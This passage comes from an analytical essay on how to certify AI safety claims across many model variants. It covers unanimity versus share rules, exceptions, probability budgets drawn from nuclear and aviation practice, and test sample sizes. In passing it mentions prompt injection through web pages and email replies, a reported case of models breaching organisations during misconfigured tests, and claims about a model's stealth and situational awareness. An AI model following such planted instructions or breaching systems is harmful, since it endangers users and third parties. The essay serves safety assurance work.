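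Let $N$ be the full list of variants and $\mathcal{W}$ the collection of sufficient sets. List and colleagues show that $\mathcal{W}$ is what mathematicians call a filter, which means that it has three properties:

- The full list is sufficient and the empty set isn't: $N \in \mathcal{W}$ and $\emptyset \notin \mathcal{W}$.
- Adding variants to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient: if $M \in \mathcal{W}$ and $M \subseteq M'$, then $M' \in \mathcal{W}$.
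- The overlap of two sufficient sets is sufficient: if $M \in \mathcal{W}$ and $M' \in \mathcal{W}$, then $M \cap M' \in \mathcal{W}$.

The overlap property matters most. Suppose claim A is true in exactly the variants in $M$, and claim B in exactly those in $M'$. If both sets are sufficient, both claims pass. "A and B" follows from them, so it has to pass too. But it is true in exactly the overlap of $M$ and $M'$, so the overlap must be sufficient.

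On a finite list, we can keep taking overlaps until we have used every sufficient set. The variants that remain form a core, $C$, which is itself sufficient and so can't be empty. A claim then passes exactly when it is true in every variant in the core:

$$\text{the claim passes} \iff \text{it is true in every variant in } C.$$

A variant outside the core never affects a result. Sensitivity rules out such variants, so the core must be the whole list, and the rule is unanimity.

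### What "all but a few" has to mean

A certifier who wants to allow exceptions has to give up one of the five conditions. Sensitivity is the natural choice, because a negligible variant's result shouldn't matter. The other four conditions still require a core, but it can be smaller than the full list. The variants outside the core are the exceptions, and they are the same for every claim. A rule that allows any few exceptions, rather than a fixed few, therefore violates at least one of the other four conditions.

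List and colleagues regard naming exceptions as one of the least interesting ways around their theorem, since the rule still requires unanimity, only over fewer variants. That is an advantage for certification, because a named exception narrows a claim and readers know exactly which variants the claim still covers.

The core can't depend on the test results. If a certifier waits for the results and then drops whichever three variants failed, she is using a share rule, even if she names all three in the certificate, because with another claim she would have dropped a different three.

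It's harder to accept that an exception for one claim must apply to all of them. Suppose the company's exceptions include the fine-tuned version in the strongest set-up when the attacker is a customer's employee. This exception may be reasonable for the dangerous task. But the company could then also certify that the model never leaks one customer's data to another, even if it leaks the data to that employee in that same case.

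The certifier can avoid this by recording each claim's exceptions separately. If claim A holds outside the exception set $E_A$, and claim B holds outside $E_B$, then "A and B" holds outside $E_A \cup E_B$, the set of variants that are exceptions to at least one of them. This method is sound, but the exceptions accumulate. Twenty claims with three different exceptions each could rule out all 60 variants. If all the exceptions come from the same six variants, the combined claim still holds for the other 54.

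### Infinite lists

The proof that a core exists requires a finite list of variants. If the list is infinite, we could instead pass any claim that is true in all but finitely many variants, and this rule would meet the first four conditions. If two claims are each true in all but finitely many variants, then both are true together in all but finitely many, so the overlap property holds. But this rule has no core, because for every variant there is a sufficient set that excludes it.

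This would be a poor rule for safety. A tester could put any amount of harmless text in front of a dangerous request, with each length counting as a separate variant. A claim could then fail at every length up to a million words and still pass because it holds at every greater length. The failures would include nearly every prompt people write.

The rule also violates sensitivity, since changing the result in one variant can't turn finitely many failures into infinitely many. List and colleagues prove that if we require sensitivity, unanimity is again the only rule left, even on an infinite list.

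Mathematicians also say "almost all" when the exceptions have a probability of zero, and this can mislead in a similar way. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can take any value in a range. If a claim fails only at a temperature of exactly zero, a temperature picked at random from the range has a probability of zero of triggering the failure, but users often set the temperature to zero on purpose.

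Real lists of prompts are finite, because every model has a maximum input length. Any claim therefore holds for "all but finitely many" prompts on such a list, even if it fails on every one, so the certifier still has to name her exceptions.

### Twenty claims that can't all be true

The share rule violates the second condition, because claims can pass separately even though they can't all be true together. Suppose the company makes twenty safety claims about the same 60 variants, and each claim is false in three variants, with no overlap between claims. Each claim is true in 57 variants, so all twenty pass at 95%. But $20 \times 3 = 60$, so every variant makes one of the claims false. A customer who relies on all twenty certificates is relying on a combination of properties that no variant has.

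This is a version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but we know that one will. If we raise the threshold for belief above 99.9%, the same problem arises in a larger lottery.

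For a fixed number of claims, a high enough threshold does prevent contradictions. List and colleagues restate a theorem that says how high it has to be. Call a set of statements minimally inconsistent if they can't all be true, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. Let $k$ be the size of the largest such set among the statements under consideration. The statements that pass are certain to be consistent if the share required is above

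$$\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

In the company's case, the twenty claims and the statement "at least one of the twenty is false" form a minimally inconsistent set of 21. Each claim therefore has to be true in more than 20/21 of the variants, or 95.2%, so the 95% threshold is slightly too low. With 60 variants, this means at least 58.

To see why this works, suppose all 21 statements pass, so each is false in less than 1/21 of the variants. Even if no two are false in the same variant, that leaves at least one variant in which all 21 are true, which is impossible.

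But avoiding contradiction doesn't entitle the certifier to combine the claims. If each of the twenty is true in 58 of the 60 variants, they may fail in 40 different variants. "All twenty are true" would then hold in only 20 variants, far below the threshold each claim had to meet. The threshold for $m$ claims is $m/(m+1)$, which rises with the number of claims, so with 59 claims and 60 variants the certifier can't allow any exceptions. If she also considers other statements logically connected to the claims, $k$ may be larger still.

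The share rule does work if the variants can be ordered so that every safety claim is true up to some point and false after it. Suppose 60 variants, ordered from the weakest attacker to the strongest, meet this condition. A claim then passes at 95% exactly when it is true in the 57th variant. All the claims that pass are true in that variant, so the certifier can safely combine them. List and colleagues prove a similar result for majority voting, where the majority's judgments match those of the middle voter.

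However, the exceptions in such a case are always the three strongest attackers, and few certifiers would choose to ignore them. Real variants also rarely rank in the same order for every claim. One version may be weak against experts, while another resists experts but follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page.

### Counting the same model ten times

Even for a single claim, the result of the share rule depends on how finely the certifier divides the list. Suppose the certifier replaces the single entry for the customer-fine-tuned version with ten customers' models, which all behave the same way. There are now 13 versions and $13 \times 3 \times 5 = 195$ variants. The three failures become 30, so the failure rate rises from 5% to about 15%, though nothing about the models has changed.

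| List of variants | Variants | Failures | Share in which the claim is true | Result at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 60 | 3 | 95.0% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned version split into ten | 195 | 30 | 84.6% | Fail |
| Standard release split into ten | 195 | 3 | 98.5% | Pass |
| Unsuitable set-ups removed | 32 | 3 | 90.6% | Fail |

A company that wants to pass can split the versions that do well into several entries, for example by listing ten regional copies of the standard release. An honest certifier can also change the result without meaning to. Removing the set-ups that didn't fit the product or the attackers improved the list but turned a pass into a fail.

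The claim fails on all four lists under the unanimity rule but passes on all four under the named-exception rule, as long as the certifier has described the exceptions in words: the fine-tuned version in the strongest set-up against the expert, the organised group or the customer's employee. That description covers any number of fine-tuned models.

Splitting can still matter under these rules if the ten models behave differently, for instance if one fails against a novice. The result should then change, because the certifier has learned something about the models.

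One way to repair the share rule is to weight each variant, perhaps by how much people are expected to use it. If the certifier splits a variant into ten, she also splits its weight, and the total stays the same. This solves the counting problem, but if twenty claims each fail on a different 5% of the weight, no variant satisfies all of them.

Very uneven weights can avoid that problem too. Suppose ten variants have 9.6% of the weight each, and the other fifty share the remaining 4%. A claim that fails in any of the ten gets at most 90.4% and doesn't pass, while one that holds in all ten gets at least 96% and passes. This weighted share rule gives the same results as a rule that names the fifty as exceptions, so the certifier could just name them instead.

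### Four million regressions

The best argument for share rules is that requiring every variant to pass is too strict to be useful, because a long enough list nearly always contains a failure. Economists had the same debate in the 1990s over what makes countries' economies grow. Their regressions estimated how growth varies with one factor while holding others constant. The results depended on which other factors the researcher included, and theory gave little guidance on that choice.

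In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer had proposed extreme bounds analysis, which checks whether a finding survives every choice. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, describes how it works for growth:

1. Pick a variable to test, such as how many years a country's economy has been open to trade.
2. Run a regression that includes this variable, a few standard variables and up to three others from a large pool.
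3. Repeat this for every possible choice of the others.
4. Take the lowest estimate minus two standard errors (a measure of its uncertainty) and the highest estimate plus two.
5. If the range between them includes zero, the variable isn't robust.

A single regression can make a variable fail, so this is a unanimity rule. Levine and Renelt used it in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (1992) and found that almost all the results in the literature were fragile. Minier's *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions* reports that only investment, initial income and secondary school enrolment were robust, while more than 30 other variables failed.

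Sala-i-Martin thought the test was at fault. He ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, and 58 failed. Only the Confucian share of the population passed, and it mostly identified the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Income in 1960, tested in the same way, also failed, even though it was statistically significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions.

His alternative calculates, for each regression, how confident we can be that the effect is positive or that it is negative. It then averages this confidence over all the regressions, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. At a threshold of 95%, 21 of the 59 variables pass. We can also count from his published results how many would pass under two other rules.

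| Rule | Variables that pass, out of 59 |
|---|---|
| Extreme bounds | 1 |
| Significant in at least 95% of regressions | 3 |
| Average confidence of at least 95%, equal weights | 16 |
| Average confidence of at least 95%, weighted by fit | 21 |

The second rule, a plain share rule, adds only two variables to the one that passes the extreme bounds test. Most of the increase comes from averaging and weighting. The number of revolutions and coups, for example, was significant in under 3% of regressions, but it passes the weighted test with 99.5% confidence because a few regressions that fit well have nearly all the weight. With equal weights, its confidence is about 70%. Sala-i-Martin acknowledges that a regression can fit well for the wrong reasons, which would make these weights misleading.

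In *Truth and Robustness in Cross-country Growth Regressions*, Hoover and Perez compared the two approaches on simulated data, where they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's test rarely passed an irrelevant variable, but it also missed nearly all the relevant ones. Sala-i-Martin's test found most of the relevant variables but passed many irrelevant ones. For a certifier, passing an irrelevant variable is like certifying a false safety claim, and missing a relevant one is like refusing to certify a true claim. Certifying a false claim can hurt people who trusted the certificate, so a certifier has more reason than an economist to prefer Levine and Renelt's stricter test.

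### When a failure is only a bad description

The economists' regressions were competing descriptions of the same world, so a variable could fail in one of them because that description was wrong. Ericsson gives a simple example in *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*. A variable's true effect is 1, but the estimate falls to −0.5 if the researcher leaves out a second variable that also matters. The range from −0.5 to 1 includes zero, so the variable fails, even though the correct regression estimates its effect precisely.

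A certifier has the same problem if one of her set-ups has a faulty scoring rule. But if customers can buy a model version that fails, its failure is real and not the result of misdescribing a safer version. The economists' argument therefore supports leniency towards rival descriptions of one system, but gives little reason to excuse a failure in one of several real systems.

Even for rival descriptions, there is a better method than counting how many support a claim. Ericsson describes proposals to drop regressions that fit the data badly and apply the extreme bounds test to the rest. One of these, by Granger and Uhlig, keeps only the regressions that explain nearly as much of the variation in the data as the full one does. This is close to a named-exception rule, because it excludes regressions for fitting badly rather than for giving an unwelcome estimate.

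Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, go further and argue that economists need only one regression. They start with a general model that includes all the variables and simplify it as far as the data allow. In the theorem's terms, this is a core with a single member, so the conclusion depends entirely on choosing that member well.

Another solution is to narrow the claim. Minier repeated Levine and Renelt's test on the poorest 75% of countries, and five variables that had failed on the full set passed, including government spending and taxes. She chose the cut-off arbitrarily, so her results don't show that 75% is the right one. But they show that a claim can fail for a list as a whole and still be true throughout a large part of it that we can describe in advance.

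A result can pass the extreme bounds test and still be wrong if every regression leaves out the same important variable. The test's outcome can also depend on how the researcher describes the choices. Ericsson notes that replacing one of two optional variables with the difference between them can change the bounds, although the two pairs carry the same information. Listing regressions twice doesn't affect whether they all agree, but describing the choices differently can add new regressions.

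### Do safety claims need to combine?

Defenders of the share rule could object that safety work doesn't need claims to combine, because a certificate usually covers one claim and most readers want to know about that claim. If a claim stands alone, this is a good answer to the lottery paradox, although the rule's result still depends on how finely the certifier divides the list.

But a safety case joins most of its claims with "and". The company's 1% claim might require that its filter blocks most dangerous requests, that customers can't switch the filter off, and that the test prompts were as good as a real attacker's. The argument works only in variants where all three are true.

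A certifier might check each sub-claim with a share rule and then deduce the main claim from the results. List and colleagues call this kind of method premise-based. It avoids contradictions if the sub-claims are logically independent, because the share rule is never applied to the main claim itself. But in the example with twenty claims, the certifier would conclude that all twenty are true, even though at least one is false in each of the 60 variants.

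It would be safer to apply the share rule only to the main claim. The certifier would check, variant by variant, whether all the sub-claims are true, and then count the variants where they are. In the example, she would find none. This method also limits the exceptions, because if the main claim may fail in only three variants, its sub-claims may fail in only three variants between them. The problem returns if the company has separate safety cases for hacking, weapons and data leaks, each allowed to fail in three variants. A customer who uses the product for everything relies on all three cases, which together could fail in up to nine variants.

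Some safety arguments claim only that a model lacks at least one of two capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either stealth or situational awareness. If one version of a model lacks only stealth and another lacks only situational awareness, then "the model lacks at least one of them" is true of both versions, but neither "the model lacks stealth" nor "the model lacks situational awareness" is.

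Some critics of supervaluationism object to results like this because they think an "or" sentence shouldn't be true when neither of its parts is. List and colleagues describe an alternative, Strong Kleene logic, which works out the verdict on a compound sentence from the verdicts on its parts. It would leave this claim undecided, because both parts are undecided. The company would then lose a valid argument, since each version does lack an ability it would need to cause severe harm. For both "or" and "and", the certifier should work out the whole sentence within each variant before combining the results.

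## Grounds for declaring a variant negligible

The named-exception rule allows a claim to fail in variants that the certifier listed beforehand, but it doesn't specify which variants she may list. If any variant can go on the list, a company can get almost any claim certified by saying that the variants where it fails are negligible. Each exception therefore needs a reason that an outsider can check.

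A certifier might call a variant negligible because it is impossible, too improbable, too mild, outside the stated use, or already covered by another safeguard. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used such exclusions for decades. Their numerical cut-offs don't transfer well to AI, but the conditions they attach to those cut-offs mostly do.

### Impossible variants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks designers of nuclear power plants to "practically eliminate" any accident that would release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too early for people nearby to take protective action. Its 2024 guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, allows a designer to show either that the accident is physically impossible, which the IAEA prefers, or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

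"Physically impossible" means the laws of nature rule the accident out. The designer can't rely on a pump starting or an operator pressing the right button, because pumps and operators sometimes fail. The IAEA acknowledges that only very specific cases qualify.

Few AI variants would qualify either. A model that accepts only text can't follow an instruction hidden in a photograph, unless another program transcribes the photograph first. Most claims that an AI system "can't" do something depend on someone having configured a network, an account or a filter correctly. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, so the test environments were not closed, as had been assumed.

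If a variant is impossible only while some control works, the certifier should treat it as covered by a safeguard and ask for evidence about that safeguard.

### Variants that are too improbable

Several industries have put numbers on "too improbable", but they use them for different purposes.

| Where | Cut-off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, "very unlikely" events | Below 1 in 100 million per year | Analysts leave them out |
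| Yucca Mountain, "unlikely" events | From 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 per year | Analysts leave them out of the groundwater and human-intrusion assessments only |
| Aircraft, "extremely improbable" failures | At most 1 in a billion per flight hour | The failure may have catastrophic effects |
| New nuclear plants, core damage | Typically below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Designers still have to plan for a molten core |

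Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the site the US government chose for a nuclear waste repository. Its cut-offs come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) and apply to "features, events and processes", such as earthquakes and volcanic activity.

An earlier version of *Limits on performance assessments* expressed the lower cut-off as 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which is the same annual rate. But the regulations now also require projections for up to a million years, and an event just below the cut-off has about a 1% chance of happening in that time. To interpret a probability, a certifier needs to know whether it is per year, per conversation or per some other unit. If a model causes some harm in 1 in 100 million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day, the harm happens about once a day.

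In aviation, "extremely improbable" is easier to grasp from its verbal definition than from the number. European guidance, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), uses the term for failures that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

Aircraft designers also can't use a low probability to dismiss the failure of a single part. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) tells them to assume that any one component may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely. They can dismiss a combination of failures only if its joint probability is extremely low. The FAA has since replaced this circular with *AC 25.1309-1B*, which has a section on justifying assumptions and data sources.

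The DC-10 airliner shows how an argument about combinations can go wrong. It had three hydraulic systems to move its flight controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the manufacturer, the FAA and United Airlines had considered the loss of all three so remote that pilots needed no procedure for it. In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst, and all three systems failed. The crew steered with engine thrust and reached the airport at Sioux City, but the aircraft broke up on landing and 112 of the 296 people on board died.

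Suppose each of three systems fails on 1 flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 1 flight in a billion. But if one burst disk can destroy all three, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of such a burst, however reliable each system is by itself.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) points out that an error in a risk calculation can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake. If they have, the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. This is a good reason for the IAEA's requirement of high confidence. The IAEA also says that meeting a probability target isn't enough, and wants the argument to rest mainly on engineering analysis.

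AI raises a further problem that fan disks don't, because an attacker who learns that one version of a model is weak will use that version. So evidence that ordinary customers rarely use a variant may support an exception for accidents, but it's very weak support for an exception for misuse. For misuse, the certifier would need evidence that attackers can't find or reach the variant, which is evidence about a safeguard.

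### Whether anyone may ignore a small probability

Philosophers call the practice of ignoring very small risks the de minimis principle, after the legal maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. This was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and Buffon observed that such men don't worry about it.

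Nicholas Smith defended a modern version in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). He argues that making decisions is a practical activity, and no practical activity can require infinite precision. A carpenter only has to cut a plank to within some tolerance. Similarly, in any given situation, a rational person may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small threshold.

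Lundgren and Stefánsson reject the principle in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). They argue that it either requires people to ignore risks they clearly shouldn't, even somebody's certain death, or is unusable for people with limited time and information. The way we divide up a risk can produce this dilemma. If someone is certain to die this year, the chance that it happens in any particular second is only about 1 in 32 million, which is below most thresholds. Adding the seconds back together avoids this, but with a less obvious risk, somebody has to identify all the parts first.

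Smith is right that analysis has to stop somewhere, because a certifier who had to investigate every conceivable variant would never sign anything. But this only justifies leaving a risk unanalysed, which doesn't remove it. The certifier is also deciding how much risk to tolerate on behalf of other people, who may be hurt if she tolerates too much.

A single cut-off also applies no matter how bad the outcome is. An event that has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year and would kill a billion people causes an average of ten deaths a year. So a cut-off is easier to defend if it gets stricter as the harm gets worse and someone keeps track of the total risk it leaves out.

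### One budget for all the exceptions

Keeping track of the total is simple arithmetic. Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the events that the certifier has excluded, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ over the same period. The chance that at least one of them happens is

$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_n) \le p_1 + \dots + p_n.$$

If twenty excluded events each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probability that at least one occurs can therefore be as high as 1 in 500, or 0.2%. If the events are independent, it is 0.1998%. If they tend to happen together, it may be much lower, but the sum is an upper limit in every case.

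The certifier can also start from the total chance she can accept for everything she leaves out. If that is 1 in 10,000 and there are twenty exclusions, an equal split allows 1 in 200,000 for each. She can allow more for one exclusion if she allows less for the others.

Aviation's figure of 1 in a billion came from such a budget. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours. According to the European guidance that Sassofia reproduces, regulators assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily", because without an assumed number nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target until they had analysed all its systems together. An aircraft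 with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the target accident rate.

Where a plant has a target frequency for large or early releases, the IAEA similarly requires designers who argue from probabilities to show that the combined frequency of all the sequences they exclude is below that target. The Yucca Mountain cut-offs apply to each event separately, with no limit on the total. A hundred excluded events, each with a chance just under 1 in 100 million per year, could have a combined chance of nearly 1 in a million per year.

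A joint budget also removes the incentive to split a variant into several unlikely ones, since their probabilities still add up to the same total. But it only covers risks that somebody has listed and estimated. A certifier who can't put even a rough upper limit on a variant's probability can't count it against the budget, and will need another ground for excluding it.

### Variants that are too mild

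The Yucca Mountain rules also allow analysts to leave out events that are likely enough to count if including them wouldn't significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. A neighbouring rule, available from FindLaw, requires a technical basis for including or excluding each item.

A certifier can apply the same test to AI by estimating the total harm with and without the variant and checking whether the difference matters for the claim. Suppose that, in the variant, a customer's employee can get an AI agent to send a stranger an innocuous email. This may make no difference to a claim about preventing serious financial losses.

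However, a mild event can lead to a serious one. For example, the stranger's reply could contain a hidden instruction, which the agent might follow. So the certifier has to consider what the event makes possible as well as the immediate damage. Mild harms also add up, as small probabilities do, so a thousand small leaks of personal data may be worse than one large leak.

The Yucca Mountain rules also account for effects that are mild at first and grow. For the period after 10,000 years, analysts must include general corrosion and climate change, even if their effects were small in the first 10,000 years. Similarly, an AI company could find that a weakness hardly matters during a trial with 50 customers but becomes serious when thousands join.

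Calling a variant mild because it only just misses the limit amounts to changing the claim. Suppose the claim is "under 1%" and a variant's rate is 1.1%. If 1.1% is acceptable, the company should claim "under 1.2%" and show that every variant meets that limit.

### Variants outside the stated use

A safety claim only has to cover the use it names. If a company certifies a model for summarising legal documents, it may reasonably leave out variants in which the model controls a chemical plant. The strongest ground for leaving a variant out is that customers can't use the model that way, and the next best is usage data showing that they don't. Terms of service are much weaker evidence, because they show only what the company has asked people to do.

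This ground doesn't apply to something that customers do routinely. The IAEA makes designers consider all of a plant's normal operating modes, including refuelling and periods when the containment (the structure that keeps radioactive material in) is open. They must do this even though the plant spends most of its time generating power with the containment closed. Similarly, if the company sells fine-tuning as a feature, fine-tuned models are part of normal use, even if most customers never order one.

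Intended use is harder to apply as a ground for exclusion when the safety claim covers misuse. Attackers are outside the intended use by definition, so a company that excludes all unintended use also excludes the people the claim is supposed to protect against. The certifier should therefore allow this ground only for a limit on the product itself, such as a version or a feature, and not for a limit on people's motives.

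The limit should also appear in the claim. A customer who reads "the model completes the task in under 1% of attempts" won't guess that the figure excludes the version he bought.

### Variants covered by another safeguard

A company may accept that a model fails in some variant but argue that something else prevents the harm. For example, the model might give dangerous instructions, but a filter blocks them before the user sees them. This is probably the most useful of the five grounds for AI, since developers already rely on several layers of protection. It's also easy to abuse, because a company can excuse the weaknesses of each layer by pointing to the others.

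The IAEA doesn't let designers justify weakening one layer of defence by pointing to the others. When designers rely on safeguards to show that an accident is extremely unlikely, they have to consider whether there are enough safeguards, whether these work in the conditions of the accident, and whether they are independent of one another. Supporting systems, such as the power supply, need to be as reliable as the safeguards they support. The IAEA also wants few safeguards to depend on operators, and an assessment of whether operators will have the information and time to act.

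A certifier can ask an AI company the same questions:

- Did anyone test the safeguard in this variant, or only in easier ones?
- Could one mistake disable both the model's refusals and the safeguard?
- If a person has to respond to an alert, how long does she have, and can she stop the model herself?
- Did the original test already include the safeguard?

The last question checks for a form of double counting. If the model failed in testing even with the filter on, the company can't cite the filter as the reason the failure doesn't matter.

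Two safeguards can share a weakness even when different teams built them. For example, a filter trained on the same data as the model may miss the same disguised requests. The certifier needs results from testing both together, because multiplying their separate failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

### Residual doubts in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a method for building and reviewing safety cases. Reviewers look for defeaters, and the developer tries to remove each one by changing the system or the argument. A defeater that nobody can remove may stay in the case as a residual doubt only if someone explicitly assesses and accepts the risk. Exceptions need a similar process, but they concern variants in which the claim may be false rather than doubts about the argument.

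Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They list Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of residual doubt, about whether the reasoning is strictly deductive, whether the evidence is good enough, and whether a logically valid step is sound in its context. They suggest adding a fourth, about outside conditions the developer doesn't control.

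An example from Barrett and colleagues shows why accepting a doubt can be difficult. In their safety case, the company commits to taking a model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. If there is a residual doubt about detecting the attack within a day, someone has to estimate how likely late detection is and how much harm it would do. But nobody can describe the attack, because the monitoring is there to catch attacks that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 has no procedure for making this estimate. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from whatever happens.

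They also calculated how quickly small doubts add up. This small part of one safety case has seven components, and its conclusion depends on all of them. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, the total doubt can't exceed 5%. Split equally, that allows about 0.7% doubt per component, so each needs about 99.3% confidence.

The sum is a safe upper limit on the overall doubt whether or not the components are independent, for the same reason that a budget of exceptions is, although Barrett and colleagues describe the calculation as assuming independence. The limit may be far too pessimistic if the same underlying worry appears in several components. But a company that can't reach 99.3% on each component can't claim 95% overall just because none of its doubts seems large.

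### How developers justify what they leave out

AI developers already exclude some kinds of harm from their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, one of which is whether a company documents the risks it excludes and justifies excluding them. A company can justify an exclusion well by citing scientific literature, publishing its own threat modelling, or naming outside experts who agreed.

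| Score for justifying exclusions | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as being plausible, severe and measurable, but don't explain why the excluded risks fail to meet them. Measurability is a strange criterion for this purpose, because a risk may still be large even if a company can't measure it and so can't set a test threshold for it.

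Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the existing studies "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That criticism may be fair, but weak evidence of danger doesn't show that these risks are negligible. None of the five grounds covers a variant that nobody knows much about, so it has to stay on the list as an open question.

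These scores cover only what companies published in their frameworks, so a company may have good reasons that it kept private, and Anthropic replaced its scored framework in February 2026. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind's 10% also looks harsh. A company can meet the criterion by covering all the main risks and breaking down loss of control into parts, and Stelling and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with covering all four suggested areas and doing some of that breaking down. Still, the five zeros are hard to attribute to these limits, since even a short explanation would have earned some credit.

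### The exception record

A certifier can avoid most of these problems by filling in a short record for each exception.

| Entry | What it should contain | An entry to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | The version, set-up and threat model | "Some fine-tuned models" |
| Ground | One of the five grounds, and the limit it has to meet | "Low risk" |
| Evidence | Tests, usage data or analysis that an outsider can check, and the share of the joint budget if the ground is improbability | "Expert judgement" |
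| Owner | A named person with the authority to withdraw the exception | "The safety team" |
| Event that reopens it | Something observable that would make the ground doubtful | "If circumstances change" |

Suppose the invented company proposes the following exceptions for its three failing variants, all of which involve the customer-fine-tuned version in the strongest set-up.

| Entry | Lone expert | Organised group | Customer's employee |
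|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Too improbable | Covered by customer vetting | Covered by limits on staff accounts |
| Evidence | Few customers are experts in the task | A written vetting policy | None yet |
| Owner | Head of misuse monitoring | Head of customer vetting | Head of account security |
| Event that reopens it | An expert attempts the task | A vetted customer turns out to be a front | A customer raises its staff's limits |
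| Does the ground hold? | No | No | Not yet |

The number of experts among ordinary customers is the wrong evidence, because a single expert who wants to do the task can seek out the fine-tuned version. The proposed event for reopening the decision is also a poor choice, because the harm may have happened by then. A better trigger would be any sign that the fine-tuned version has become easier for outsiders to reach.

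**The organised group.** Vetting is a separate safeguard that the original tests didn't include, but a written policy doesn't show that it works. An organised group could set up a respectable-looking business to get through vetting, and the company could pay a team of testers to try this. If vetting reliably stopped them, the exception would have some support, though the company would still have to consider groups that take over an existing customer's account.

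**The customer's employee** is the most promising case of the three. If every customer that fine-tunes the model limits its staff to fewer steps than the strongest set-up allows, an employee can't reproduce the conditions in which the model failed. The failure counts until the company has checked the account settings and shown that employees can't raise the limits or get round them by splitting the task across several sessions.

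The other grounds don't justify declaring any of the three variants negligible, because all three are possible, the task is dangerous by definition, and the company sells fine-tuning. The company can't cite the model's existing safeguards either, because the claim was about the model with those safeguards in place. It also proposed its exceptions after seeing the results, which would be a reason for suspicion even if its evidence were better.

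So the original claim shouldn't get a certificate. The company could instead exclude the fine-tuned version and say so in the claim's wording. Adding mistaken access brought the list to 40 variants, and this exclusion would cut it to 30, six of which still have no test results. Customers who fine-tune the model would then have no assurance about the version they use.

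## How much testing the claim needs

The invented company's claim involves two numbers that are easy to mix up. One is how often the model completes the dangerous task within a variant, which the company says is under 1% of attempts. The other is the share of variants in which that rate is 1% or higher.

Suppose a list has 1,000 variants. Model A completes the task in 0.5% of attempts in every variant, so the claim is true everywhere. Model B completes it on every attempt in five variants and never in the other 995. Both models average 0.5%, and a tester who made one attempt in each of a few hundred random variants would struggle to tell them apart. But anyone who finds one of Model B's five bad variants can get the dangerous result every time. A certifier therefore has to work out separately how many variants to test and how many attempts to make in each.

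### Where 299 comes from

Let $p$ be the true rate in one variant. If the attempts are independent, the chance that $n$ attempts all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The certifier wants a test that a model with a rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time, so she needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

If 299 attempts produce no failures, they support the claim that the failure rate is under 1% at 95% confidence. More generally, $n$ attempts without a failure rule out failure rates above about $3/n$ at the same confidence.

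She can also choose a test that allows for an occasional failure. At the same confidence, 473 attempts with at most one failure support the claim, as do 628 with at most two. But she has to make that choice before testing starts. If she makes 299 attempts, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 473, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

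### What counts as one attempt

The attempts have to be independent, and 299 rewordings of the same request are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in families of $m$ similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, then $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

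With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 attempts provide about as much evidence as 157 independent ones. If all of them are clean, they rule out rates above roughly 1.9%, which isn't enough to support the company's claim.

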